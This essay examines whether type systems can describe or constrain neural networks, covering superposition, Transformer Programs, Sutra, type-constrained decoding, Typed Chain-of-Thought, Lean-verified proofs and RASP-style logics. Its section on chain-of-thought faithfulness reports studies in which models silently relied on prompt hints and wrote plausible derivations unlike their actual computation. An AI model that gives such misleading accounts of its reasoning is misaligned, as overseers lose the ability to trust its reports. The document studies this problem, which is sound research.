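A fold with addition, starting at 0, turns the list 3, 5, 2 into $((0+3)+5)+2 = 10$. Its type is

$$\mathrm{fold} : (S \times X \to S) \times S \times \mathrm{List}\,X \to S.$$

In a recurrent network, $S$ is the set of possible state vectors, $X$ is the set of possible inputs, and training supplies the function $S \times X \to S$. The match is exact, but it also holds for random weights, as the type of a whole transformer does. It explains how the network reuses its weights along a sequence, but not what the network has learned to do with them. This half of the proposal appealed to programmers. *A Purely Functional Typed Approach to Trainable Models (Part 1)*, for instance, builds heavily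 on the post in working code.

Interpretability research kept the comparison with programs but mostly dropped the types. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor, its activations to memory, and a feature direction to a variable. The comparison doesn't include types. The unit of analysis also shrank from the whole representation at a layer to single directions within it. Olah argued that understanding a program requires splitting its memory into variables with coherent meanings, whereas modularity only makes understanding easier. The omission of types is understandable because compilers usually discard type declarations, and a reverse engineer has to infer them from how the instructions use each memory location. Types could conceivably be inferred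 the same way in a network, but only after finding the corresponding locations.

### A token and a position in one vector

A small example with two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and two positions, first and second, shows why that is difficult. A typed program would store a token and its position as a pair of type $\mathrm{Token} \times \mathrm{Position}$ and reject any attempt to use the position where a token belongs. The original transformer instead adds a token vector to a position vector and starts the residual stream from the sum. (Many newer models supply the position inside the attention heads.) How much later layers can recover about the token or the position from the sum depends on the vectors learned in training.

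| Layout | "cat", first | "cat", second | "dog", first | "dog", second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Shared coordinates, position at half strength | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Shared coordinates, equal strength | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

When token and position occupy separate coordinates, their sum keeps them apart as well as a pair does, but nothing enforces the separation. A component that should read the token from the first two coordinates might read the last two instead. For any word in second position it would get $(0,1)$, which is also the encoding of "dog", so it would process the word as "dog".

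Reading a mixture can be useful. If $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the first and third coordinates, then $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_3 - 1)$ is 1 when "cat" comes first and 0 in the other three cases. A typed language would not allow adding a token to a position, but the resulting function, from $\mathrm{Token} \times \mathrm{Position}$ to yes or no, is well typed. Networks compute with pairs by mixing their components like this, so a checker that banned the mixing would ban useful computation along with the errors.

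When position shares coordinates with the token at half strength, all four vectors are different, so no information is lost. A first coordinate above 0.75 means "cat". But no weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the positions, because the four vectors lie on a line along which the positions alternate between first and second. An observer who looked for types as directions would find the token and wrongly conclude that the network had no record of position. At equal strength, the information is lost, because "cat" in second position and "dog" in first give the same vector.

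*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Anthropic, 2021) points out that every layer reads the residual stream through an arbitrary linear map and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the maps without changing the model's behaviour. An attributed type would therefore have to refer to a subspace rather than a range of coordinates. In practice, the coordinates of trained models do differ from other directions in the stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. If that is right, the difference is a side effect of the optimizer and gives little reason to assign types to coordinates.

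### Superposition and the rule of one type

In a simple type system, every value has one type, and a value of a sum type carries a tag that identifies its variant. Activations in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, carry no such tag. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept more features by letting their directions overlap.

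Suppose it spaces five directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, with B and E on either side of A. If B and E are both fully active, their sum is

$$B + E = 2\cos(72^\circ)\,A \approx 0.62\,A.$$

So the same vector can mean either "A at 62% strength" or "B and E together", and it doesn't determine which reading is right. Some type systems also allow a value to have several types, but those types all hold at once, as when 3 is both a natural number and an integer.

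A network can tolerate this if the ambiguous combinations are rare. Suppose each of the five features is either fully on or off, independently of the others. If each is on 1% of the time, two or more are on for about one input in 1,000. If each is on half the time, that happens for 81% of inputs. The accuracy of a reading therefore depends on the inputs, whereas a program's types depend only on its text. An attacker could choose inputs that produce the ambiguous combinations, and Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail.

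The overlaps also affect the weights. Two unrelated features can appear connected just because their directions aren't quite perpendicular. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these apparent connections "interference weights" and describes them as a central issue in moving from explaining one example to analyzing the model in general. Typing rules are general statements, so this problem applies directly to them.

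### Transformers with declared variables

One way to prevent the overlap is to give every variable its own coordinates. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers with this constraint in *Learning Transformer Programs*. Each variable has a fixed number of possible values, $k$, and is stored in $k$ coordinates, exactly one of which is 1. Each attention head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It learns a table of which keys match which queries and copies the value from the nearest matching position. It then appends the result to the residual stream as a new variable, so it never overwrites anything. Friedman and colleagues also added heads that count and MLPs that work as lookup tables.

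Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with soft mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until a fixed procedure can convert the network into a Python program.

In the simplest experiment, the network read strings such as "a1b2b2a" and had to give the number that had followed the final letter earlier in the string, here 1. A model with two layers of one head each answered perfectly on held-out strings, and its code showed that the two heads formed an induction circuit. The best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks and reached 98.4% and 75.7% on the other two. The programs also labelled names of people, places and organizations in news text better than a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. But standard transformers did better on most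 of the algorithmic tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

The declared variables were not always readable. In the news task, each word had several variables with 32 possible values, and training determined which words got which value. One value covered "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". The designer had fixed the number of values, but someone still had to work out what each one meant.

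Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found more serious problems. Earlier work had scored each output token separately, which hides how often the complete answer is wrong. One program for ranking symbols by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

A program that counts how often each symbol occurs scored 100% on its test sample, yet it returned six for an input of seven 4s. Its code counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required a seven. In effect, the program had the wrong output type, which came from the training data. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered correctly on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six.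 This check is exhaustive for that small domain but doesn't extend to longer inputs.

### Sutra

Reserving a block of coordinates for every variable takes many dimensions, while simply adding vectors loses structure. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, with a hidden state being the sum of vectors for the concepts it encodes. With one vector per word, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum. Vector symbolic architectures, an older field, address this by binding each item to a role before adding.

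Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, builds a typed programming language on this idea. Programs in Sutra compile to graphs of tensor operations, which standard neural-network software can run and train. The vectors come from an existing embedding model, a network that turns text into vectors, whose weights stay frozen. Each role has its own rotation matrix $R$. To store the name Alice and the colour red in one vector, a program computes, apart from rescaling,

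$$v = R_{\text{name}}\,a + R_{\text{colour}}\,r,$$

and it recovers the name by undoing the rotation:

$$R_{\text{name}}^{\top} v = a + R_{\text{name}}^{\top} R_{\text{colour}}\,r.$$

The last term is noise. In hundreds of dimensions, this noise is rarely close to any stored word, so the program picks the word closest to the result. Records with eight fields decoded perfectly with all four embedding models Leonhart tried, including a protein model. With 48 fields, accuracy ranged from 42% to 93%.

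Sutra has types such as number, string, vector and fuzzy truth value, which guide the compiler. If the types in an assignment disagree, the compiler issues a warning but still builds the network, and the result is what Leonhart calls a "semantically meaningless but mathematically valid output". Sutra therefore doesn't provide Milner's kind of guarantee.

The more unusual claim is that training can end in readable source code. Leonhart wrote a rule that assigns a word to a class if the word is similar to that class's prototype vector and not to the other prototypes. With five classes of ten words each, training the prototypes raised accuracy from 18.7%, about chance, to 100% in all three runs. Leonhart measured accuracy on the training words and presents the result as a check that gradients pass through the compiled program, not as evidence of generalization.

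A second version had three classes of eight words and added a gain that multiplies every similarity. Training moved the gain from 1 to about 1.43 in both runs. Leonhart then wrote the trained gain into the source as a constant, recompiled, and supplied the same trained prototypes. The scores matched to within about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

So the demonstration wrote one number back into the source, while the prototypes, with 768 numbers each, remained outside it as ordinary vectors. Exact recompilation isn't much of an achievement in itself, because anyone can write a network as source code by typing in all its weights. Sutra's appeal is that the surrounding rule is short and readable, but Leonhart wrote that rule before training began.

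Training can also make the rule harder to interpret as logic. Sutra's logic represents false, unknown and true as −1, 0 and 1, and its formulas for "and" and "or" match the standard truth tables exactly only at those values. A gain of 1.43 turns any similarity above about 0.70 into a number greater than 1. The source still in effect combines its inputs with "and", but those inputs may no longer be truth values.

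### Rejection, preservation and barriers

A type checker rejects a program with type errors before it runs. Training is the nearest thing to this in an ordinary network. If one layer handles another's output incorrectly, the loss tends to rise and the weights change. But training reduces the average loss over the training data, so it can leave rare errors of this kind in place, and the correction stops when training ends.

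Type preservation during execution has a partial counterpart in transformers. In Anthropic's framework, information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. The framework also describes hints that some components do delete information, by writing the negative of what they read. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports such erasure in a four-layer transformer and shows that it can mislead a common method of interpreting what intermediate layers contribute to the output. A feature found at one layer may therefore not survive to the next. Transformer Programs guarantee that features survive, because they only append to the stream, but the stream then grows with every head. An attention-only model with 32 layers of 32 heads and only 32 values per variable would need $(2 + 32 \times 32) \times 32 = 32{,}832$ coordinates.

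Abstraction barriers are harder to find. A programmer can store dates as day counts and let the rest of the program use them only through operations such as "add a week", so the storage can change without breaking other code. In a standard transformer, by contrast, every later layer has access to the whole residual stream. Space in the stream is also scarce. According to Anthropic's framework, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which favors reusing space over reserving it.

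Designers can partly restrict how layers share information. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) splits the residual stream so that only attention writes to one half and only the feed-forward layers (MLPs) write to the other, but both kinds of layer still read the two halves combined. Transformer Programs also restrict what layers can read, except at the final step, where a classifier adds up weighted contributions from all the variables.

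Lee and colleagues traced a ranking error to that step. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the second answer should have been 3. A head in the typed part of the program correctly counted four 4s, but the error arose when the classifier combined this count with everything else. Before the classifier added the count's contribution, answer 3 led answer 4 by 15.89 to 15.80. The contribution lowered the score of answer 3 by 8.58 and that of answer 4 by only 1.45, so the program answered 4 again.

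### Types that hold approximately

A type attributed to a network will nearly always have exceptions. It can still explain something if it predicts what happens when someone swaps or removes an activation, which is all that many scientific generalizations do. But exceptions can accumulate over a long computation, whereas a sound type system gives the same assurance after a thousand steps as after one. If a type held for 99% of inputs at each layer, and failures were independent, it would hold through 50 layers for only about 61% of inputs.

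Leonhart measured this kind of decline in a chain where each recovered item became the role for the next record. Decoding was perfect for the first two links but fell to chance, one in 84, by the eighth. Noise accumulated even though every link used the same well-defined operation.

Rounding an approximate program to an exact one can also make it much less accurate. At one point in training, Lee and colleagues' soft addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got only 14.2% right. Much of the soft model's accuracy evidently depended on mixing several choices within a component, which a description listing only each component's most likely choice would have missed. Anyone who proposes an approximate type for a network should therefore say how often it fails, on which inputs, and over how many steps it has been checked.

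## Type-checking what a model writes

Types apply exactly to some of what language models write, such as TypeScript programs and Lean proofs. These are texts in a formal language, so we can check them by rule without knowing how the model represents a variable. A developer can run the checker on the finished text and have the model try again after an error. Constrained decoding uses a checker during generation to block each token that would make a well-typed result impossible.

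### Constrained decoding, token by token

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a decoder for a large part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. It repeats four steps:

1. The language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The decoder draws one token according to those probabilities.
3. A checker determines whether the text so far, with that token added, can still grow into a well-typed program.
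4. If it can, the decoder keeps the token. Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.

The marker that ends the program passes only if the program is already complete and well typed. An ordinary type checker can't do step 3, because it checks only finished programs.

In one example, the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number but `parseInt` needs a string. Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but passes a number where a string belongs. The checker rejects this and searches for operations that produce a string from a number. It finds that every number has a `toString` function that returns a string, so it allows `.toString()`, which CodeLlama then chose.

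The decoder keeps a partial program only if it has some well-typed completion, so any program it finishes is well typed. This guarantee would hold even if the model's weights were random, so it requires no knowledge of the network.

In experiments by Mündler and colleagues, 94% of the compilation errors in programs that models wrote without constraints were type errors. Constrained decoding cut compilation errors by more than half, and the number of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% to 5.5% when models wrote new code or translated existing code.

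Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that constraints usually made programs less likely to pass their tests. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5 32B solved 82.3% of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. Biagiola and colleagues blame gaps in the checker, which doesn't support all of TypeScript. In one program, the model began writing a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would define further down. TypeScript allows this but the checker doesn't, so the decoder blocked the name partway through. The model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, so the program was well typed but incorrect.

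Constraints helped with TOML, a much simpler language for configuration files, where the checker was complete. The gain was 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. So the harm seems to come from incomplete checkers, and a complete checker is harder to write for a richer type system.

### Gavranović's objection and a dependent pair

In an April 2026 discussion of the blog post *Types and Neural Networks*, Bruno Gavranović, who works on category theory and deep learning, objected more generally that constrained decoding acts only when the model generates text. It blocks some outputs but doesn't update the weights, so the model still assigns high probability to the blocked tokens.

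In announcing the post, Gavranović (2026) wrote that it began with the question of how to train a network to generate a dependent pair that is correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the type of the second component depends on the value of the first. Take a number $n$, either 1 or 2, together with a list of exactly $n$ names:

$$(n : \{1, 2\}) \times \mathrm{Vect}\ \mathrm{String}\ n.$$

Suppose a model writes 1 first 60% of the time but then usually lists two names anyway.

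| Output | Probability without constraints | Probability with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then one name | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1, then two names (ill-typed) | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0 |
| 2, then two names | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

The checker can't block the initial 1, because a list with one name would complete it correctly. It can only force the list to end after one name. One-name lists therefore rise from 6% of outputs to 60%, although the model nearly always produced two names without the checker. If the model generated freely and the ill-typed outputs were discarded, only 0.06/0.46, or 13%, of the remaining outputs would be one-name lists.

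Gavranović's alternative is to build the type into the network's output and train on that. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarizes the construction for a sum type $A + B$. One trainable function gives the probabilities of the two variants, another produces a value of $A$, and a third produces a value of $B$. The same idea carries over to the dependent pair. One part of the network gives a probability $p(n)$ to each length, and another takes the chosen $n$ and gives a probability $q(v \mid n)$ to each list $v$ of exactly that length. If a training example is the number 2 with the list "Ada, Alan", the loss is

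$$-\log p(2) - \log q(\text{Ada, Alan} \mid 2),$$

and reducing it makes both the length and the names more likely. The network has no way to output a 1 followed by two names. Training also adjusts the same probabilities that the network later uses to generate, with no mask in between.

This doesn't establish that the typed network would learn better. An ordinary model trained on the same examples would also learn to write 2 before two names, and one reader of the post asked how the proposal differed from typical training. Another answered that the model would choose only among well-typed alternatives. A third doubted the approach would get much attention without a working demonstration. The post's main evidence comes from chess. According to TechFeed's summary, GPT-4 plays at an intermediate level and makes illegal moves in 30% of games, while the far smaller AlphaZero is superhuman and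 never makes one. But AlphaZero was also trained specifically on chess and searches ahead before it moves, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from building in the rules.

Other methods bring types into training less radically. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a reward of 1 for each program that passed the checker and 0 otherwise. On the benchmark above, Qwen's score with constraints rose to about 77%, still below its score without them. For the smallest model the gap closed, but only because its unconstrained score fell by 3.7 percentage points. They attribute the fall to the reward favouring programs that were well typed but wrong. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) instead turns existing programs into sequences of typing decisions and trains models on those.

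Gavranović also points out that for rich type systems, no checker can always determine whether the start of a program can be completed to a given type. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, completing a Lean term of a given type can amount to proving a theorem, so a perfect checker for step 3 would have to determine which theorems have proofs. Typed training has the same problem. If a network has to produce a number and then a proof that the number is prime, it can pick 9, which is a well-typed number, but there is no proof to complete the pair. The list example avoids this difficulty only because there are lists of every length.

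### Typed Chain-of-Thought

A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is usually ordinary prose and has no type checker. Perrier (2025) tries to supply one in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, proposing by analogy with Curry-Howard that a faithful chain of thought should correspond to a well-typed program.

The type system covers numbers, simple units such as dollars and counts, and a few rules:

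- Extract-Number has type $\mathrm{String} \to \mathbb{Q}$, where $\mathbb{Q}$ is the type of fractions.
- Compute-Add and Compute-Mul have type $\mathbb{Q} \times \mathbb{Q} \to \mathbb{Q}$.
- Therefore has type $\mathbb{Q} \to \mathrm{Answer}$.

Perrier prompted GPT-5 to write its steps in this format. Text patterns match each line to a rule, and GPT-5 handles the lines the patterns miss. The software then checks the types and builds a graph of which steps use which numbers. For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, the typed steps are $6 \times 20 = 120$ and $120 + 67 = 187$.

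A chain receives a certificate if it passes one of two gates. The relaxed gate requires a typed path from the premises to the answer, with at least 30% of steps meeting their rules' conditions. The strict gate raises that threshold to 80%, requires consistent units in 80% of operations, and adds a check for numerical consistency. GPT-5 attempts each question three times. The final answer is the most common one among the certified attempts, and the system abstains if there are none.

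Perrier tested this on 199 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 69.8% with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict gate, compared with 19.6% for GPT-5 when it gave only answers. Most of the shortfall came from abstaining. The relaxed gate certified at least one attempt for 140 questions, and its score corresponds to 139 correct answers.

The answer-only baseline is weak because it doesn't separate the benefit of types from the benefit of writing out steps. Perrier also reports results for 1,200 individual typed attempts, more than three for each of the 199 questions. Accepted and rejected attempts together were right 63.5% of the time, so much of the gain probably came from writing out the steps. Perrier's own ablations suggest that types contributed more, since accuracy fell to 41.2% without type checking and to 35.7% when every attempt could vote. It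 is unclear why a vote among all attempts would do so much worse than a typical attempt.

The certificate is still a useful filter. Attempts that passed the relaxed gate were right 87.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those that failed it. But this is a statistical association, and it is easy to produce wrong answers that pass and correct answers that fail. A wrong solution to the raspberry problem, $6 + 20 = 26$ and $26 + 67 = 93$, would satisfy every type and unit rule. In another of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends \$500 in May and \$60 less in June. The typed program reached the correct total of \$940 but labelled the 60 as a count, so the strict gate rejected it for subtracting a count from dollars.

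The link to Curry-Howard is also weak. Read as a proposition, the type $\mathbb{Q}$ means only that some fraction exists, and 0 and 187 both prove that. A program could prove that the bush has 187 raspberries only if its type encoded the problem. Both gates also allow ill-typed steps, so they lose the guarantee that makes a typed program a proof.

### From a certified text to the process behind it

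Perrier calls a well-typed chain a certificate of "computational faithfulness", meaning that the chain reflects the computation behind the answer. The supporting evidence is that in 81% of certified attempts, the typed program substantially matched the prose reasoning. But GPT-5 wrote both the program and the prose, so we can infer little about its activations from their agreement. Perrier concedes that the chains don't necessarily drive the model.

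Better typing rules wouldn't close this gap. Suppose one prompt contains the raspberry problem and another contains the same problem with a hint that the answer is 187. On the first prompt, the network multiplies and adds. On the second, it copies the hint and then writes steps that lead to it. If the two chains are identical, a checker must give the same result for both, so we can't use its result to determine which process produced them.

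The hint example is realistic. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews experiments in which models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model wrote a plausible derivation of an answer it had been given, but its circuits showed a different computation.

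*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the text and letting the model continue. If they replace $6 \times 20 = 120$ with $6 \times 20 = 130$ and the answer changes from 187 to 197, the model used that step, but if the answer stays at 187, the model bypassed or corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* injects errors in this way.

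Other researchers look at activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare the residual stream at the answer position when a model answers directly and when it reasons first, to see whether both answers rely on the same features. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks internal states alongside the written words and finds that the two follow more similar paths when the reasoning is faithful, especially near the end.

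Types could help with such tests. According to Perrier's graph, changing the 120 should change the answer but not the extracted 67, and an experimenter could check this step by step. The types would supply the prediction, but the evidence of faithfulness would come from the experiment. A typed program does explain an answer when a separate interpreter runs the program and returns the result. We then know exactly how the answer was computed, though not why the model wrote that program.

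### Certain theorems, unexplained discoveries

Lean proofs have none of the weaknesses of Perrier's certificates. Every step must pass the type checker, and the type is the statement of the theorem. If checking a text could explain the process that produced it, checking a Lean proof should do so.

Henry Yuen spent years studying quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how quickly the chance of winning every copy of a game shrinks as the number of copies grows, when the players share entangled particles. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks at least polynomially and left open whether it shrinks exponentially. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it does, with a formalization in Lean. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) accepts the result but writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI also supplied a document describing the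 model's reasoning, which Yuen found "interesting but opaque" because it goes straight from the problem statement to the key idea. Yuen expected that checking the calculations might take an afternoon and would still leave it unclear why anyone would have tried this approach.

Yuen lacks two explanations here. The first is why the theorem is true, which mathematicians may learn by studying the proof. The second is how the network came to write the proof. Studying the finished proof cannot guarantee an answer to that, because many different searches could have produced the same text.

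OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 made this situation common. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 cases the post counts, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For the rest, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof oneself. That seems too strong, since anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, but Friedman is right that repeating it doesn't teach anyone the argument.

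The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so it must have some fairly reliable way of finding proofs, but we don't know what it is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the released proofs came with their prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, and it objects to OpenAI's description of these summaries as "reasoning traces". Full transcripts would show which approaches the model wrote down and abandoned. Researchers would still need to test whether those written attempts reflected the computation that found the proof, as they do with any other chain of thought.

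## Transformers described as programs and logical formulas

Checking a transformer's output does not explain how the transformer computed it. Some researchers have tried to describe that computation in a formal language. Most of their results are theorems about every transformer of a certain design, whatever its weights. Extracting a readable program from one trained transformer is a different and harder task.

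### RASP

Finite automata give recurrent networks a natural symbolic counterpart, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wanted one for transformers. They designed a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its values are sequences with one entry per input position and matrices with one entry per pair of positions. It has three basic operations:

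- An elementwise operation computes each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position in existing sequences, as an MLP does.
- `select` compares a key at every position with a query at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as being equal. The resulting matrix corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a matrix and a sequence of values. For each query position, it averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does.

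These operations are enough to find the majority symbol of a string such as `abbab`.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let every position select every position | A 5 × 5 matrix of "true" |
| 2 | Mark each a with 1 and each b with 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Aggregate these marks | 0.4 at every position |
| 4 | Mark and aggregate the b's in the same way | 0.6 at every position |
| 5 | Compare the two averages | "b" at every position |

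The program contains no loop over the string because it processes all positions in parallel. Both averages use the same selection, so a single attention head can compute them, and the MLP after it can make the comparison. In general, a RASP program for a task gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for a transformer to solve the task.

Weiss and colleagues tested these numbers by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best models exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the eighth. The RASP programs for reversing a string and for sorting both need two layers. When the researchers trained models with only one layer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, but models for sorting still reached 99.0%. The attention patterns of the one-layer sorting models suggest that they counted how often each symbol occurred and used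 the counts to produce the sorted order, which works when the alphabet is small. In the two-layer models for reversal, the first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the RASP program attends to all positions equally. A RASP program therefore shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but a trained transformer may solve it differently.

The compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) removes this uncertainty by turning RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know what the resulting network computes because they wrote the program. Such networks are somewhat artificial. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they use only hard attention, which gives no weight to unselected positions, and often have more layers than they need.

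### Three correspondences with logic

Other researchers ask which sets of strings a transformer can recognize when the strings can be any length. Logicians have long studied the same question for formulas. The answer for transformers depends heavily on how one idealizes them, as the majority task shows.

| Formal language | Idealized transformer | What the theorem establishes | "More b's than a's" |
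|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | Each head attends to exactly one position, with no position encodings | Transformers and programs recognize the same sets of strings | Impossible |
| FO(M) | Numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Every transformer has an equivalent formula | $\neg\, \mathsf{M}i.\, a(i)$ |
| C-RASP | Ordinary soft attention to earlier positions | Every program has an equivalent transformer | $\#a < \#b$ |

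The B-RASP result comes from *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023). A language is a set of strings. It is star-free if one can build it from finite sets by taking unions, joining strings end to end, and taking complements (all the strings outside a set). The set containing `ab`, `abab`, `ababab` and so on is star-free because one can define it by forbidding strings that start with `b`, end with `a`, or contain `aa` or `bb`. Linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what has held since some earlier position, defines exactly the same languages.

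The set of strings made up of an even number of a's is not star-free. In a long run of a's, a first layer can single out the first position, since it has nothing to its left. A second layer can then single out the second position, and so on. A network with a fixed number of layers can single out only so many positions this way, so it treats longer runs, such as 100 a's and 101 a's, alike. This result depends on the assumption about position encodings, because a network whose encodings mark each position as odd or even can recognize the set.

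Real attention is soft, meaning that it averages over many positions. An even average over $n$ positions needs weights of $1/n$, which a computer with fixed precision rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, estimate that this happens at about 2,000 tokens for an 8-bit number format and about 100 million for a common 16-bit one. They therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. They prove that for any such transformer that answers yes or no, a single sentence in FO(M) gives the same answer on all inputs of every length.

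First-order logic has quantifiers for "some position" and "every position". As *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes, these are enough for hard attention but not for soft attention. FO(M) adds a majority quantifier, where $\mathsf{M}i.\,\varphi(i)$ is true if at least half of the positions satisfy $\varphi$. For example, $\neg\,\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)$ means that fewer than half of the positions are a's. To prove the theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal replace each part of the transformer with a circuit whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on, and then apply a known equivalence between such circuits and FO(M). The theorem shows that transformers can be translated into FO(M) sentences, but not the reverse. They expect that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer.

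Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, looked for programs that soft attention can definitely run. They objected that RASP assumes MLPs can compute any function and uses attention patterns that soft attention may only approximate. Programs in their language, C-RASP, count how many positions so far meet a condition, then add and compare the counts. An attention head that attends evenly to these positions can compute each count divided by the number of positions, so every C-RASP program compiles into a soft-attention transformer that is correct at every input length.

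For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance. The program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and records a violation wherever the closing count is higher. It accepts a string if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. For `())(`, the opening counts are 1, 1, 1, 2 and the closing counts are 0, 1, 2, 2. The final counts are equal, but there is a violation at the third position, so the program rejects the string.

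All three theorems are about the weights a transformer could have. An upper bound such as FO(M) shows what no setting of the weights can do, and a lower bound such as C-RASP shows what some setting can do. Neither identifies what a given trained model does; even a transformer with random weights can be expressed as an FO(M) sentence. Training may also never find weights that solve a task, though such weights exist. Yang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. People have constructed soft-attention transformers that do this, but transformers fail to learn it in practice.

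### Predicting length generalization

A theory of what transformers learn in training would be more useful, and C-RASP has contributed to one. Transformers trained on short inputs sometimes work on longer ones and sometimes fail, and copying is a standard example. An induction circuit can copy a string in which every symbol is different. If symbols repeat, the current symbol may have appeared several times before, followed by different symbols, and models trained on short strings often fail on long ones.

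*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner picks from the transformers that can accept $n$ tokens and are correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$, choosing one that nearly minimizes a measure of complexity. The measure includes the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of purely position-based attention. For a certain class of tasks, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. The theorem holds because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and long enough inputs rule out each wrong one.

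The class consists of tasks that a single idealized transformer can solve at every length while using positions only in restricted ways, such as through repeating patterns or comparisons between nearby positions. One can show that a task belongs to the class by writing a C-RASP program for it. The theorem doesn't establish how large $n$ must be, and nobody trains models with this procedure. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect to part of the complexity measure. Their argument gives a reason to expect the prediction to hold in practice, but doesn't prove that it does.

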